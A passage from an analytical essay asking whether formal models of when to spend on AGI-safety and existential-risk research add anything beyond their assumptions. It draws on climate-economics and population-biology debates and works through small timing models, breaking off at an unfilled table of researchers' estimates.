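# Do formal models of when to do existential-risk research say more than their assumptions?

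## The timing question and the charge of restatement

Existential risks are risks of events that would kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Since 2014 a small number of researchers have built timing models, which are mathematical models for working out how to spread money, labour or computing power over time to reduce such risks. Most of the models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across the whole range of mental work, and most treat its arrival date as uncertain.

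Critics charge timing models with restatement, meaning that a model's conclusions add little to the assumptions its author chose. Defenders answer that writing down the equations reveals what people disagree about and exposes mistakes that are easy to miss in prose. Both claims can be tested against evidence, but only if they are stated precisely enough that they could turn out false.

### Working now or preparing to work later

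A charitable funder with a fixed sum can pay for safety research this year, or invest the money and pay for more research later. A research group has a similar choice with its people's time. It can work on the risk now, or recruit, train and raise funds so that more people are working on it in ten years.

In a 2014 essay on the timing of labour, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord set out reasons to work on existential risk early and reasons to wait. One reason to wait is that people see distant threats badly, a problem Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later find that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. One reason to start early is that some effort compounds. Ord thinks an hour of recruiting now could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also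 has to happen in sequence, so a group that waits too long cannot make up the time by hiring more people, though Ord is least sure about this effect.

Ord suggested that quantitative models might bring large gains, but he wrote no equations. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave two short formulas for comparing work aimed at an early arrival of AI with work aimed at a late one. Michael Dickens, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, built a numerical model of a donor's spending. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, released a tool that computes a spending schedule for funders. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, replaced the funder with a regulated AI laboratory that divides its computing power among making models more capable, making them safer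 and serving customers.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is related to these models, but it is about when to launch superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, rather than when to spend on safety. Bostrom weighs the risk that waiting would remove against the deaths that would happen in the meantime. Readers directed some of the bluntest statements of the restatement charge at this paper.

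### The parts of a timing model

The modeller starts with a resource, such as money, labour or computing power. Money grows if its owner invests it. In introducing *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, the careers charity 80,000 Hours gives the example of $1,000 that earns 5% a year and becomes $17 million after 200 years. Nobody can save up labour like that, as Dickens told a reader, but recruiting is similar because it uses some labour now and yields more later. A laboratory can increase its computing power by buying chips, but a chip that sits idle today does not do double work tomorrow.

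Spending the resource adds to a research stock, which is all the useful safety research so far, treated as one quantity. The stock may shrink over time as methods go out of date. Additions to it have diminishing returns, meaning each further unit of effort achieves less than the one before. Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this when nobody knows how hard a problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, and the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total.

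How a modeller applies diminishing returns affects the best timing. If returns diminish within each year, a rush is wasteful and steady spending looks better. If they diminish only with total spending, a late rush is no more wasteful than steady spending, provided it finishes before AGI arrives.

Two further parts of the models deal with the arrival of AGI. The timeline distribution is the set of probabilities a person assigns to the possible arrival dates. Cotton-Barratt uses just two periods, the next 20 years and the 50 after that. Dickens uses a continuous curve with a long tail, so someone whose middle estimate is 30 years still assigns some probability to 300 years. The success curve is the assumed relation between the research stock when AGI arrives and the probability of a good outcome. Dickens assumes that safety requires a fixed but unknown amount of research and that everyone dies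 if the stock falls short. Because that amount is unknown, the probability of success rises gradually as the stock grows.

The last component is a discount rate, which gives less weight to later outcomes. One reason to include it is that another catastrophe might strike first and make the preparation useless. The second is that the person choosing may care less about later years.

With these parts in hand a modeller can score any spending schedule. The schedule fixes the research stock R(t) that would exist in each future year t. The success curve Q turns that stock into a probability of success, the timeline distribution supplies the probability p(t) that AGI arrives in that year, and D(t) is the discount:

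V = Σ p(t) × Q(R(t)) × D(t)

The best schedule is the one with the highest V. Dickens instead scores a schedule by the value of the money left over after AGI arrives safely. Some modellers add a fire alarm period just before AGI, when the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend its remaining money quickly. Gan's model has no timeline distribution, because the laboratory's choices determine when it reaches each level of capability.

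These models make two kinds of assumptions. Parameters are numbers the user must supply, such as the return on investments or the middle estimate of when AGI will arrive. Structural assumptions determine the form of the equations, including who decides, what affects what, and by which function. Dickens lists several of his own, including that one decision-maker stands for all the donors who support AI safety, that money turns into research instantly and at any scale, and that only one extinction event is possible. A user can change a parameter in seconds, but changing a structural assumption usually means building another model, so a user who tries many numbers may never learn how the structure affected the results.

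### Three versions of the charge

The logical version of the restatement charge is that the premises already entail the conclusion, so the mathematics adds nothing new. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* wrote that "the choice of ethical framework of course trivially overdetermines the answer" and called the rest "fancy dress-up work". The framework counts only the interests of people alive today. If AI is the only way to make those people immortal, and society should gamble as much as it takes for their sake, the calculation is bound to favour the gamble. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom had combined this stance with a crude measure of welfare that ignores much of what living people want, such as for the world not to end.

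The commenter allowed that tracing an assumption's consequences might be worthwhile, and mainly wanted Bostrom to tell readers at the outset how much depended on this one. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the framework as the whole truth, and defended "working out what follows from various possible theoretical positions" as ordinary philosophical practice. Gan is similarly modest about the numbers in his model, which he says describe a conditional scenario based on judgments about risk.

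It is logically correct that the models' conclusions restate their assumptions, but this is true of every valid deduction, including those nobody calls empty. The charge would be more serious if a single premise determined the answer and the other inputs made no difference. Anyone can test this by holding that premise fixed and varying the others. With the same ethical framework, the launch times in Bostrom's tables range from immediately to never, depending on the initial risk, the speed of safety progress and the discount rate. The framework therefore favours accepting risk but doesn't determine the launch date.

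The psychological version says that anyone who held the premises already held the conclusion. It can be false even when the logical version is true, because people do not see everything their beliefs imply. The best evidence for it comes from Dickens's account of his own modelling. In an earlier draft, he gave money no value after AGI, so his imaginary donor could buy only safety research. He later worried that this "trivialized the question", since a donor with one thing to buy should obviously buy a lot of it. He rebuilt the model with other uses for the money and reached the same qualitative conclusion.

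His worry applies more to how much a donor spends than to how fast. A donor with only one use for money will clearly want to spend heavily on it, but must still choose between some research now and more research later, and the draft's premise doesn't settle that choice. Even so, the finished model confirmed what Dickens already suspected, which he counts in its favour. He argues that people reason badly about exponential growth, and that a calculation can at least show that an intuition doesn't rest on that kind of mistake.

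The practical version of the charge is that uncertainty about the inputs outweighs whatever the model derives, even if the mathematics leads to unexpected results. Another reader of Bostrom's paper objected that the numbers "range from 0-1000 years" and could not tell what to take from them, but got plausible-looking figures after entering their own estimates. The mathematician Olle Häggström also noted in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom's conclusions vary with the parameter values, although Häggström's main objections were ethical.

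Authors who favour formal models say similar things about the inputs. Cotton-Barratt warns that explicit models "can be brittle". He collected parameter estimates from colleagues, and they differed so much that swapping one person's for another's might reverse the conclusion. The forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is "no simple model or empirical finding" for how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time, which a funder needs to know when deciding whether to wait.

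The logical and practical versions of the charge are hard to reconcile. If Bostrom's ethical framework alone fixed his answer, the answer would not range over a thousand years. A critic can still coherently hold that the framework and the parameters fix it jointly, and that nobody knows the parameters. But that is the practical version, and answering it requires better inputs, or a demonstration that the answer stays the same across all reasonable inputs, rather than better mathematics.

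### Four tests for the defence

A timing model adds something to its assumptions if it produces a result its author did not expect, reveals an inconsistency, shows which input the answer depends on, or changes a decision. The following sections apply these four tests to the models and to the record of their use.

An unexpected result is direct evidence against the psychological version of the charge. Bostrom points to a possible example in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, and intermediate progress favours the longest delays. This is because a short wait removes most of the risk when progress is fast, and waiting gains little when it is very slow. The explanation sounds obvious once stated, so surprise is hard to verify, and often the only evidence of it is the author's word. A mistake in the equations can also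 produce a surprising result, so the result has to survive checking.

Plain argument can also produce surprises. After finishing his essay, Ord added a note about a "major additional reason" for early work that Cotton-Barratt had pointed out to him. If the risk comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on it, so each extra hour counts for more. Ord had missed this, yet he needed only a few sentences and no formula to explain it. A formal model deserves credit for a surprise only if its equations contributed something that the verbal argument had not.

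A formal model makes inconsistencies easier to recognise. Suppose a funder believes that AGI will probably arrive within ten years and that unspent money will be useless afterwards, yet plans to hold most of the capital for twenty. Each belief may be reasonable on its own, and the plan may have come from general advice about patient investing. Putting all three into one calculation makes the conflict hard to miss. A model can also expose inconsistencies in the modeller's own reasoning, since the equations may contradict the modeller's verbal explanation of them.

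The natural reply to the practical version of the charge is to find the input on which the answer depends. Modellers do this with sensitivity analysis, changing inputs one at a time or together to see how much the output changes. If changing one disputed number reverses the conclusion, that number is a crux, meaning that settling the disagreement about it would change the answer. Cotton-Barratt drew this lesson from the spread in his colleagues' estimates, arguing that the parameters had received little attention and that better estimates might be easy to get. This defence works only when a few inputs matter much more than the others. If every plausible change to every input reverses the result, the user learns little more than that the question is hard.

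Changed decisions are the most useful thing a model could produce, but they are weak evidence that anyone learned from it. In December 2020 Cotton-Barratt wrote *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* after hearing several people say that the case for patience about the long-run future had persuaded them to save their money. He found the inference understandable, given a paper by the economist Philip Trammell in favour of investing, but thought it mistaken. Häggström has a worse fear about Bostrom's paper, that powerful people will take it as a guide to policy. In both cases a model would have changed what people do without improving their reasons. A changed decision therefore counts in a model's favour only if the person who made it can identify the result or input that changed their mind.

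## What a deduction from guessed premises can add

Climate economists have already had this debate. Governments set climate policy partly with integrated assessment models, which combine a climate model with an economic model. Analysts use these models to estimate the social cost of carbon, the dollar value of the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, but several of the equations in them are guesses. Biologists have had a related debate about whether a conclusion deserves more trust when several models reach it, even though all of the models are false.

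### Climate models with guessed equations

The economist Robert Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, concluded that integrated assessment models are close to useless for choosing a policy. He began with two well-known estimates of the social cost of carbon. William Nordhaus had put it at about $20 a ton or less, and favoured small cuts in emissions at first. Nicholas Stern's figures implied more than $200 a ton and drastic cuts at once. According to Pindyck, swapping their inputs would have given Stern a low cost and Nordhaus a much higher one.

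The discount rate is the input that matters most. Economists usually build it from two parts, a rate at which welfare counts for less simply because it comes later and an allowance for richer people gaining less from an extra dollar. Stern set the first part close to zero on ethical grounds and chose a small allowance, giving about 2% a year if consumption grows by 2%. Nordhaus tried to match market data and got about 5.5%. Avoiding $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $138 today at 2%, but less than $5 at 5.5%. No measurement can settle which rate is right, because the disagreement is partly about what people owe to later generations.

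Pindyck was harsher about the damage function, the equation that converts warming into lost output. Nordhaus's version is

L(T) = 1 / (1 + aT + bT²)

where T is the rise in temperature and L is the fraction of output that remains. No economic theory implies this form, and nobody has data from a world that warmed by 5°C. Modellers pick a and b so that 2 to 4 degrees of warming costs at most a few percent of output, in line with common belief. Nordhaus cited an estimate by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that 4 degrees would cost 1% to 5%, but the panel had taken it from a survey of models of the same type.

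A guess like this does little harm inside the range where everyone agrees and a lot outside it. Suppose one modeller uses only a squared term and another only a cubed term, and both set their parameter to give a 4% loss at 4 degrees. At 8 degrees, the squared term gives a 14% loss and the cubed term a 25% loss.

Modellers often handle uncertain parameters with Monte Carlo simulation, attaching a probability distribution to each one and running the model many times. Pindyck (2015) argued in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* that these distributions would be guesses too. In earlier work, he had found that three plausible distributions of future warming with the same mean and variance implied very different amounts worth paying to avoid the warming. Random draws for a and b also cannot show that the squared term should have been a cubed one.

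All this supports the practical version of the restatement charge, which is about uncertain inputs, but gives little support to the psychological version. Pindyck credits Nordhaus's early models with helping economists understand how emissions build up, raise temperatures and reduce output, and he thinks such models are useful for teaching. He comes near the logical version when he writes that there is "hardly any need for a model" once people agree on the discount rate, because switching models changes the social cost of carbon far less than changing the rate does.

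That remark seems to conflict with his complaint about damage functions. If the discount rate decides nearly everything, the shape of the damage curve can't matter much, yet he insists that a cubed term would give very different losses. Both statements can be true if the modellers all fitted their damage functions to the same common belief, because the discount rate would then have mattered most only among the assumptions that differed between models. A sensitivity analysis can identify a decisive assumption only if somebody has varied it.

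In timing models, the success curve plays the same role as the damage function in climate economics, with even less evidence to support it. Economists can measure how output responds to small changes in temperature, but no one has seen AGI arrive, so there are no observations of how the chance of a good outcome depends on the research that came before.

Defenders of climate models argue that the alternative is expert opinion, which presumably rests on an unwritten model that is harder to inspect. Pindyck accepts that expert opinion supplies the premises either way, but he would ask the experts for less. In his example, they give a 20% chance of losing 10% of output in 50 years' time, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half, for an expected loss of 7.5%. Dividing the present value of avoiding that loss by the cut in emissions needed to avoid it gives a rough social cost of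 carbon. He admits that this is also a model and that its result still depends on the discount rate. The present value of a benefit 50 years away is about seven times as high at a discount rate of 1% as at 5%.

His position therefore leaves room for small models whose users can see what drives the results. The Marginal Revolution post *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018) quotes a later conclusion in which he recommends a simple sensitivity analysis on key parameters as more informative and transparent than Monte Carlo simulation. Cotton-Barratt's two formulas would easily meet that standard, but users of a tool that computes a whole spending schedule have to take more on trust.

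Pindyck cares about a model's size because people may trust premises in a computer program that they would doubt on paper. He recalls the "Limits to Growth" simulations of the 1970s, which suggested that rich economies would collapse as they ran out of natural resources. Nordhaus and others showed that the programs amounted to a few premises about finite resources with growth rates attached. The premises ignored the fact that as a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. The charge that a model only restates its premises was fair here, although the published equations also gave critics specific claims to criticize.

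### When false models agree

Population biologists did not expect their equations to be true. Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, thought that a faithful model of an evolving community might need 100 simultaneous equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Biologists therefore have to simplify, and in his view no model can maximize generality, realism and precision at once. He preferred to give up precision, for example by assuming only that a curve rises or bends downward, without choosing a formula for it.

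Even a flexible model contains artificial assumptions, so a result may come from the biology or from a simplification. Levins therefore compared several models that shared a biological assumption but simplified in different ways. When they led to similar results, he called what they had in common a robust theorem.

Levins's main example is a species that lives in two very different habitats. If the habitats form a fine patchwork, every animal meets both, and the population grows at the weighted average of its success in each. Selection then favours specialising in the more common habitat. If conditions instead change from one generation to the next, growth multiplies over time, so one disastrous generation undoes many good ones and a varied population does better. Mathematically, selection maximises average success in the patchwork and the average logarithm of success in the changing environment.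 Levins reached the conclusion that uncertainty favours variety in each of three models: one with two distinct habitats, one with a continuous range of conditions, and one that includes genes.

Levins also described a theorem that fails the test. The standard equation for population growth implies that species with a higher growth rate have smaller populations on average. This is because the same number sets both how fast a population grows towards the maximum its environment can support and how fast it crashes when it exceeds that maximum. Biologists had not meant the number to control the crash. Adding a term for predators can reverse the result, and he declined to call the result a biological fact.

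Steven Orzack, a biologist, and Elliott Sober, a philosopher, questioned in 1993 whether agreement among models is evidence of truth. Levins (1993) summarised their reasoning in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. If one of the models is true, whatever they all imply is true, but if every model is false, what they all imply may be false too. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing. Timing models leave out so much that, by this standard, agreement among them would never prove anything.

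Levins answered that most scientific models are partly true, and that comparing them helps to find out what the true part implies. Suppose several models share a core of assumptions but simplify in different ways, and each implies the same result. If the models cover every admissible simplification, the core alone implies the result. If they cover only some, there is less assurance that it does, though the assurance grows as they cover more. Levins denied that this method could establish truth without observation, which scientists use both to choose the core and to test the predictions that follow from it.

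In *Robustness Analysis* (2006), the philosopher Michael Weisberg also answered Orzack and Sober, arguing that robust theorems are confirmed to some degree even without direct evidence for them. Corey Dethier argues that agreement among models confirms a hypothesis just as agreement among experiments does, provided the models vary in the right way.

Timing models have trouble meeting that condition. Most of them have one decision-maker and one research stock, so their agreement mainly shows what those shared parts imply. Their predictions are also hard to test, because AGI will arrive only once and the funder must choose before it does. Robustness can still answer the practical version of the charge in particular cases. If a conclusion holds for every plausible form of an equation, not knowing which form is right does no harm.

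### A two-period example

The following example appears in no published timing model. It is small enough to solve by hand, so a reader can trace each result to the assumption behind it.

A funder has a budget of 1. It spends a share x on research early and invests the rest, which grows by a factor of 1 + g before the funder spends it late. AGI arrives early with probability p, when the research stock is x. Otherwise it arrives late, when the stock is

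x + (1 + g)(1 − x) = (1 + g) − gx

With Q as the success curve, the funder wants the x that gives the highest value of

V = p × Q(x) + (1 − p) × Q((1 + g) − gx)

Suppose Q is the logarithm. V is highest where a little more early spending gains as much in the early case as it loses in the late case:

p / x = (1 − p)g / ((1 + g) − gx)

The solution is x = p(1 + g)/g, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. If Q is linear, every unit of research is worth the same, so moving one unit of budget from late to early changes V by p − (1 − p)g, whatever the funder has already spent. The funder should then spend the whole budget early if p is greater than g/(1 + g), and none of it early if p is smaller.

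If early AGI has a 20% chance and money doubles (p = 0.2, g = 1), the funder should spend 40% early with the logarithmic curve and nothing early with the linear one. The table adds a square-root curve and an all-or-nothing curve on which safety requires a research stock of 1.5.

| Success curve | Best early share if p = 0.2 | Best early share if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 40% | 100% |
| Square root | 12% | 100% |
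| Linear | 0% | 100% |
| Success only if the stock reaches 1.5 | any share up to 50% | any share up to 50% |

It is clear without algebra that a higher chance of early AGI favours early spending. If a model produced only this result, the psychological version of the charge would be justified.

The threshold g/(1 + g) is more interesting because it is the same for every smooth curve that rises with diminishing returns, including the logarithm and the square root. It is where the logarithmic answer reaches 100% and where the linear answer jumps from nothing to everything. A funder that has spent everything early has a research stock of 1 whether AGI comes early or late, so a little more research would be worth the same in both cases and the shape of the curve cancels out. Saving one small unit loses one unit of research if AGI comes early and gains g units if it comes late. The funder should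 therefore save something only if (1 − p)g is greater than p, which means p is less than g/(1 + g).

A funder whose money will double should spend all of it now if early AGI is more likely than not, however quickly returns diminish. Early research is still available if AGI comes late, so early spending covers both cases, and above that threshold the funder has no reason to hedge. Someone reasoning in words could easily miss this, because diminishing returns sound like a reason always to hold something back.

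In Levins's terms this is a robust theorem, and it is proved for a whole family of curves. The algebra also shows where it stops holding. If early research goes out of date, the late stock falls below 1, the cancellation fails and the shape of the curve matters again. The theorem also fails for the all-or-nothing curve. If success needs a stock of 1.5, a funder that spends its whole budget of 1 early never succeeds, even when early AGI has a probability of 60%. If it saves at least half, it succeeds whenever AGI comes late, which is 40% of the time. Dickens avoids such a sharp step by making the required amount unknown.

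The difference between 40% and 0%, however, comes entirely from the chosen function. Agreeing that returns diminish does not settle the answer, since the square root also has diminishing returns and gives 12%. In Levins's habitats, biology determines whether to average success or its logarithm. The closest thing the funder has is Cotton-Barratt's argument for the logarithm, which applies only over a middle range of effort. As the stock approaches zero, the logarithm falls without limit, whereas a probability of success cannot fall below zero. This unlimited fall is why the logarithmic funder always spends at least a share p early, even if its savings would grow a thousandfold. The minimum is a side effect of a convenient formula, like the crash in Levins's population equation.

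The best share to spend early can also change a lot even when choosing the wrong share loses little value. If the square-root curve is correct, a funder that spends 40% early loses a little over 2% of the best attainable value, and one that spends nothing early loses 3%. If the linear curve is correct, spending 40% early loses 15%. A modeller who reports only the best schedule leaves out how much value a funder would lose by following a different one.

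If the other premises hold, the exact rate at which returns diminish therefore doesn't change the answer for someone who puts the chance of early AGI at 60%, but it could for someone who puts it at 20%. Readers have to supply that probability themselves, but they can use the example to see which further disagreements would change the answer.

### Adding and multiplying the work of AI

The example adds early and late research together. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel questioned this step in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025). He was responding to the opinion that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", when AI systems can do much of the research, and that present work is therefore marginal. This opinion makes sense under what he called the additive model, in which alignment requires a certain total amount of research and it doesn't matter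 whether humans or machines supply it.

In his multiplicative model, humans come to manage AI researchers, and the bottleneck is how well people can direct and judge the output, so human understanding multiplies the AI's effort. He suggested that each unit of understanding people build today would be worth ten times as much in research output at crunch time.

He wrote no equations, but the two-period example can express the difference. Assume that AGI will certainly come late. In the additive case the final stock is (1 + g) − gx, so the funder should set x = 0 and save everything. In a multiplicative case, let the late output be early understanding times late effort:

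x × (1 + g)(1 − x)

This is highest at x = 1/2, whatever g is. No growth rate makes the additive model give the multiplicative model's answer. If late arrival is certain, a user who only adjusts the parameters of an additive model will find no reason to spend early unless they assume that savings lose value.

The best early share is one half because the formula gives understanding and effort equal weight. If their exponents are instead a and 1 − a, the best early share is a. It is more surprising that g drops out. In this formula, a larger multiplier doesn't justify more early work, even if it makes understanding worth ten times as much later, because it raises the value of saved money just as much.

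The intuition is correct if the AI labour is free to the funder. Let M be late research effort that somebody else pays for. Output is then x × (M + (1 + g)(1 − x)), and the best early share is 1/2 + M/(2(1 + g)), capped at 1. If the funder's money doubles, free effort equal to the original budget raises the early share to 75%, and free effort equal to twice that budget raises it to 100%. The argument for early work therefore depends on who pays for the AI researchers, which the verbal version does not specify.

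Readers of the post argued about what early work should consist of. One said the danger of using powerful models would be more of a bottleneck than a shortage of expert supervisors. This reader would work on scalable oversight, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having models debate, so that researchers could use stronger AI with the same chance of catastrophe. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody has a scientific way to estimate that chance, so "the same chance" has no clear meaning. The reader suggested instead treating two plans as equally risky if a safety team is equally worried by both.

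This dispute is hard to see in the model because x combines expertise in a research topic and tools for supervising AI into a single quantity. Another reader had found language models useful only for questions the reader could almost answer already. That fits the multiplicative model, but it is one person's experience. To choose between the formulas, we would need evidence on how much the usefulness of AI research depends on what its supervisors understand.

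### High risk and the value of reducing it

Many people who work on existential risk believe that the risk is high, perhaps 20% this century, and that reducing it has astronomical value. They usually think the first belief supports the second. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad used a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile without a further premise about the future.

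In the simplest version every century has the same value v and the same risk r of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With r at 20% the future is worth four centuries. With r at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century's value along with everything after it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. Multiplying the two gives

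f × r × v/r = f × v

The gain from halving the risk r is the same whatever r is. If r is 20%, halving it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v. If r is 2%, halving it adds 1 percentage point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v. The gain is 0.5v in both cases.

We can explain in words that high risk gives people more danger to remove and also shortens the future they would be saving, but it took a formal model to show that these effects cancel exactly. We also have better evidence than an author's word that this result was surprising, since Thorstad was arguing against a common belief that high risk strengthens the case for mitigation.

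He then tried several ways to rescue that belief. The published version of the argument, *High risk, low reward*, keeps the same calculations. If people remove a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction, pessimism lowers the value of mitigation, because a cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. If each century is worth more than the one before, mitigation is worth more, but the increase is larger when the risk is low. With value growing as the square of the number of centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v if r is 20% and 49,950v if r is 0.2%. If every century is instead worth v and the risk is a constant 20%, even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of v.

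What can rescue the belief is the time of perils hypothesis, a name that goes back to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Suppose the danger lasts N centuries with risk r in each, and the future after it is worth S. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S

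The first term is always smaller than v, so an astronomical value must come from the second. Thorstad's figures give the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%, and they show how much that value depends on N and on the later risk.

| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
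| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The formula also shows when the ordinary intuition, that higher risk makes mitigation more valuable, is right. The factor r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ rises with r until r reaches 1/N, then falls. If the danger lasts two centuries, a higher current risk makes mitigation more valuable up to a risk of 50% per century. If it lasts ten centuries, this holds only up to 10%. Someone can therefore consistently believe in both high risk and astronomical value only if they also believe that the danger will be short and the later risk tiny.

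Thorstad examined the reasons people give for expecting existential risk to fall. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad found that this hope lacked detail, and tested it using the idea that greater unity would make governments take the risks more seriously. He noted that several countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so uniting everyone under one actor would multiply the number of people it answers for by at most twenty. That increase is too small to explain the fall in risk that the belief he was testing requires.

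Thorstad took an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In Aschenbrenner's growth model, producing consumer goods raises the risk and producing safety lowers it. As a society gets richer, extra consumption adds less to welfare and survival becomes more valuable, so under suitable conditions the best policy moves enough labour and research into safety to drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objected that pessimists mostly fear new technology, such as AI or engineered diseases, and that the proofs may not carry over from consumption to technology. He added that safety research can also be dangerous, since a technology for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. He also pointed out that the result assumes societies spend optimally, while pessimists believe that societies badly neglect existential risk. Aschenbrenner's equations made these objections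 easier to state, because each objection is to a particular assumption in the model.

Thorstad set aside the reply most relevant to timing models, that advanced AI could itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under one authority able to control the other dangers. He judged the questions about AI too difficult to treat within the paper. Some timing models assume favourable answers to them. Dickens's model includes only one possible extinction event, so its funder faces no further risk of extinction once AGI has arrived safely. Someone who expects comparable dangers in every later century would have to change the model's structure, because no parameter represents those dangers.

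## Researchers' own estimates put through two simple formulas

Thorstad could reach his conclusions without knowing any real probabilities, but someone deciding which research to fund needs numbers. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt asked his colleagues for estimates to put into his two formulas. Ord had discussed much the same question in prose a year earlier, so we can see what the equations added.

### Ord's case for building capacity first

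Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* distinguishes object-level work, which is research on a particular danger, from meta-level work, which makes later efforts larger or better. Distant threats are hard to see clearly, which is a reason to postpone object-level work. Meta-level work benefits from an early start, and Ord describes three kinds.

Course setting means checking whether the whole effort is heading in the right direction. For example, a community might be training specialists in one risk when it needs generalists, and it wastes less effort if it changes course early. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. Growth can come from investment, fundraising or recruitment. Ord expected recruitment to grow exponentially until the most interested people had joined and then level off,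 and he warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it collapse.

Ord's only reason for starting object-level work early for its own sake was serial depth, the need to do some research in stages. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. In a survey of 174 experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and 2050 among the leading researchers. Ord took this to mean that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. He concluded that people should lean towards meta-level work for the next decade and do more of the object-level research after that.

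He also guessed that research on a specific risk might be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, and that labour spent on growth or course setting might produce ten times as much value. He didn't specify whether the second comparison was with the same labour used later or with direct research now, so a reader would have to decide before combining the two guesses.

The weak point was the figure of 25 to 35 years, because AI might come much sooner. Ord accepted this in his later note on Cotton-Barratt's argument. He described early object-level work as a hedge and called the effect potentially large. But an early arrival was less likely, and we need a calculation to tell which consideration is stronger.

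### Why a less likely scenario can deserve more work

Cotton-Barratt called an arrival early if it fell in the first of his two periods and late if it fell in the second. He left out later arrivals because he thought present work would matter less to them. The value of one more unit of work on either scenario is the probability of that scenario times the chance that the extra unit turns failure into success.

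To find that chance he used his logarithmic success curve, which he derived in a separate essay on problems of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt assumed there that a problem needs some fixed amount of work, between a lower limit a and an upper limit b, and that the answer is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range. The chance that z units of work are enough is then

P(z) = ln(z/a) / ln(b/a)

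and one more unit adds

1 / (z × ln(b/a))

Here z is the total work done on the problem by the time AI arrives. The factor ln(b/a) measures uncertainty about the problem's difficulty. Cotton-Barratt dropped it from the comparison because it nearly cancels. Even if one problem's difficulty might span six orders of magnitude and the other's only three, omitting ln(b/a) changes the answer by a factor of two.

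Some present work will turn out to be beside the point, so he added a relevance factor n. Writing p for the probability of a scenario and r for the total work it will receive, the value of a unit of work is proportional to p × n / r. The value of early-scenario work relative to late-scenario work is therefore

[p(early) / p(late)] × [n(early) / n(late)] × [r(late) / r(early)]

The last ratio has the late scenario in the numerator because each extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger. Suppose early AI is a fifth as likely as late AI, present work is equally relevant to both, and the late problem will get ten times as much work in total. A unit of work on the early problem is then worth twice as much as one on the late problem, though based on the probabilities alone it would be worth only a fifth as much.

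The formula also shows that the argument needs fewer premises than Ord's note lists. The note includes an expectation that the amount of labour per year will rise, but the formula requires only that the total be larger in the late scenario. This is true even if the yearly amount stays constant, because an arrival after 45 years leaves time for 4.5 times as much work as an arrival after 10. Rising labour makes the effect stronger.

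### When present work enlarges the field

The direct-work formula assumes that what people do now doesn't affect how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt didn't believe this, so he wrote another formula for the opposite extreme, in which the total work on each problem grows exponentially and all the growth comes from work already done.

If people have done h units so far, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/h. The total then stays higher by the same fraction for as long as the field keeps growing. On a logarithmic curve, a 1% increase adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the field is small or huge, so it no longer matters when AI arrives or how much work the problem will eventually receive. Relevance drops out too, presumably because present work now counts for the later work it attracts rather than for its content. What remains is

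[p(early) / p(late)] × [h(late) / h(early)]

Cotton-Barratt thought these assumptions were probably unrealistic as well. They rule out the levelling-off that Ord expected, and they treat the two problems as separate fields, where work on one never brings people into the other. He meant the two formulas to err in opposite directions, with the truth somewhere between them.

### What the Institute's researchers answered

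Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where Cotton-Barratt and Ord worked, supplied the estimates. They gave eight answers for the probability ratio after a discussion, and five for each of the other ratios without one. The last two columns of the table show how much each formula's result changes when one ratio varies across its range and the others stay at their medians. A result above 1 favours work on early scenarios.

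| Ratio | Estimates | Median | Direct-work answer | Field-growth answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
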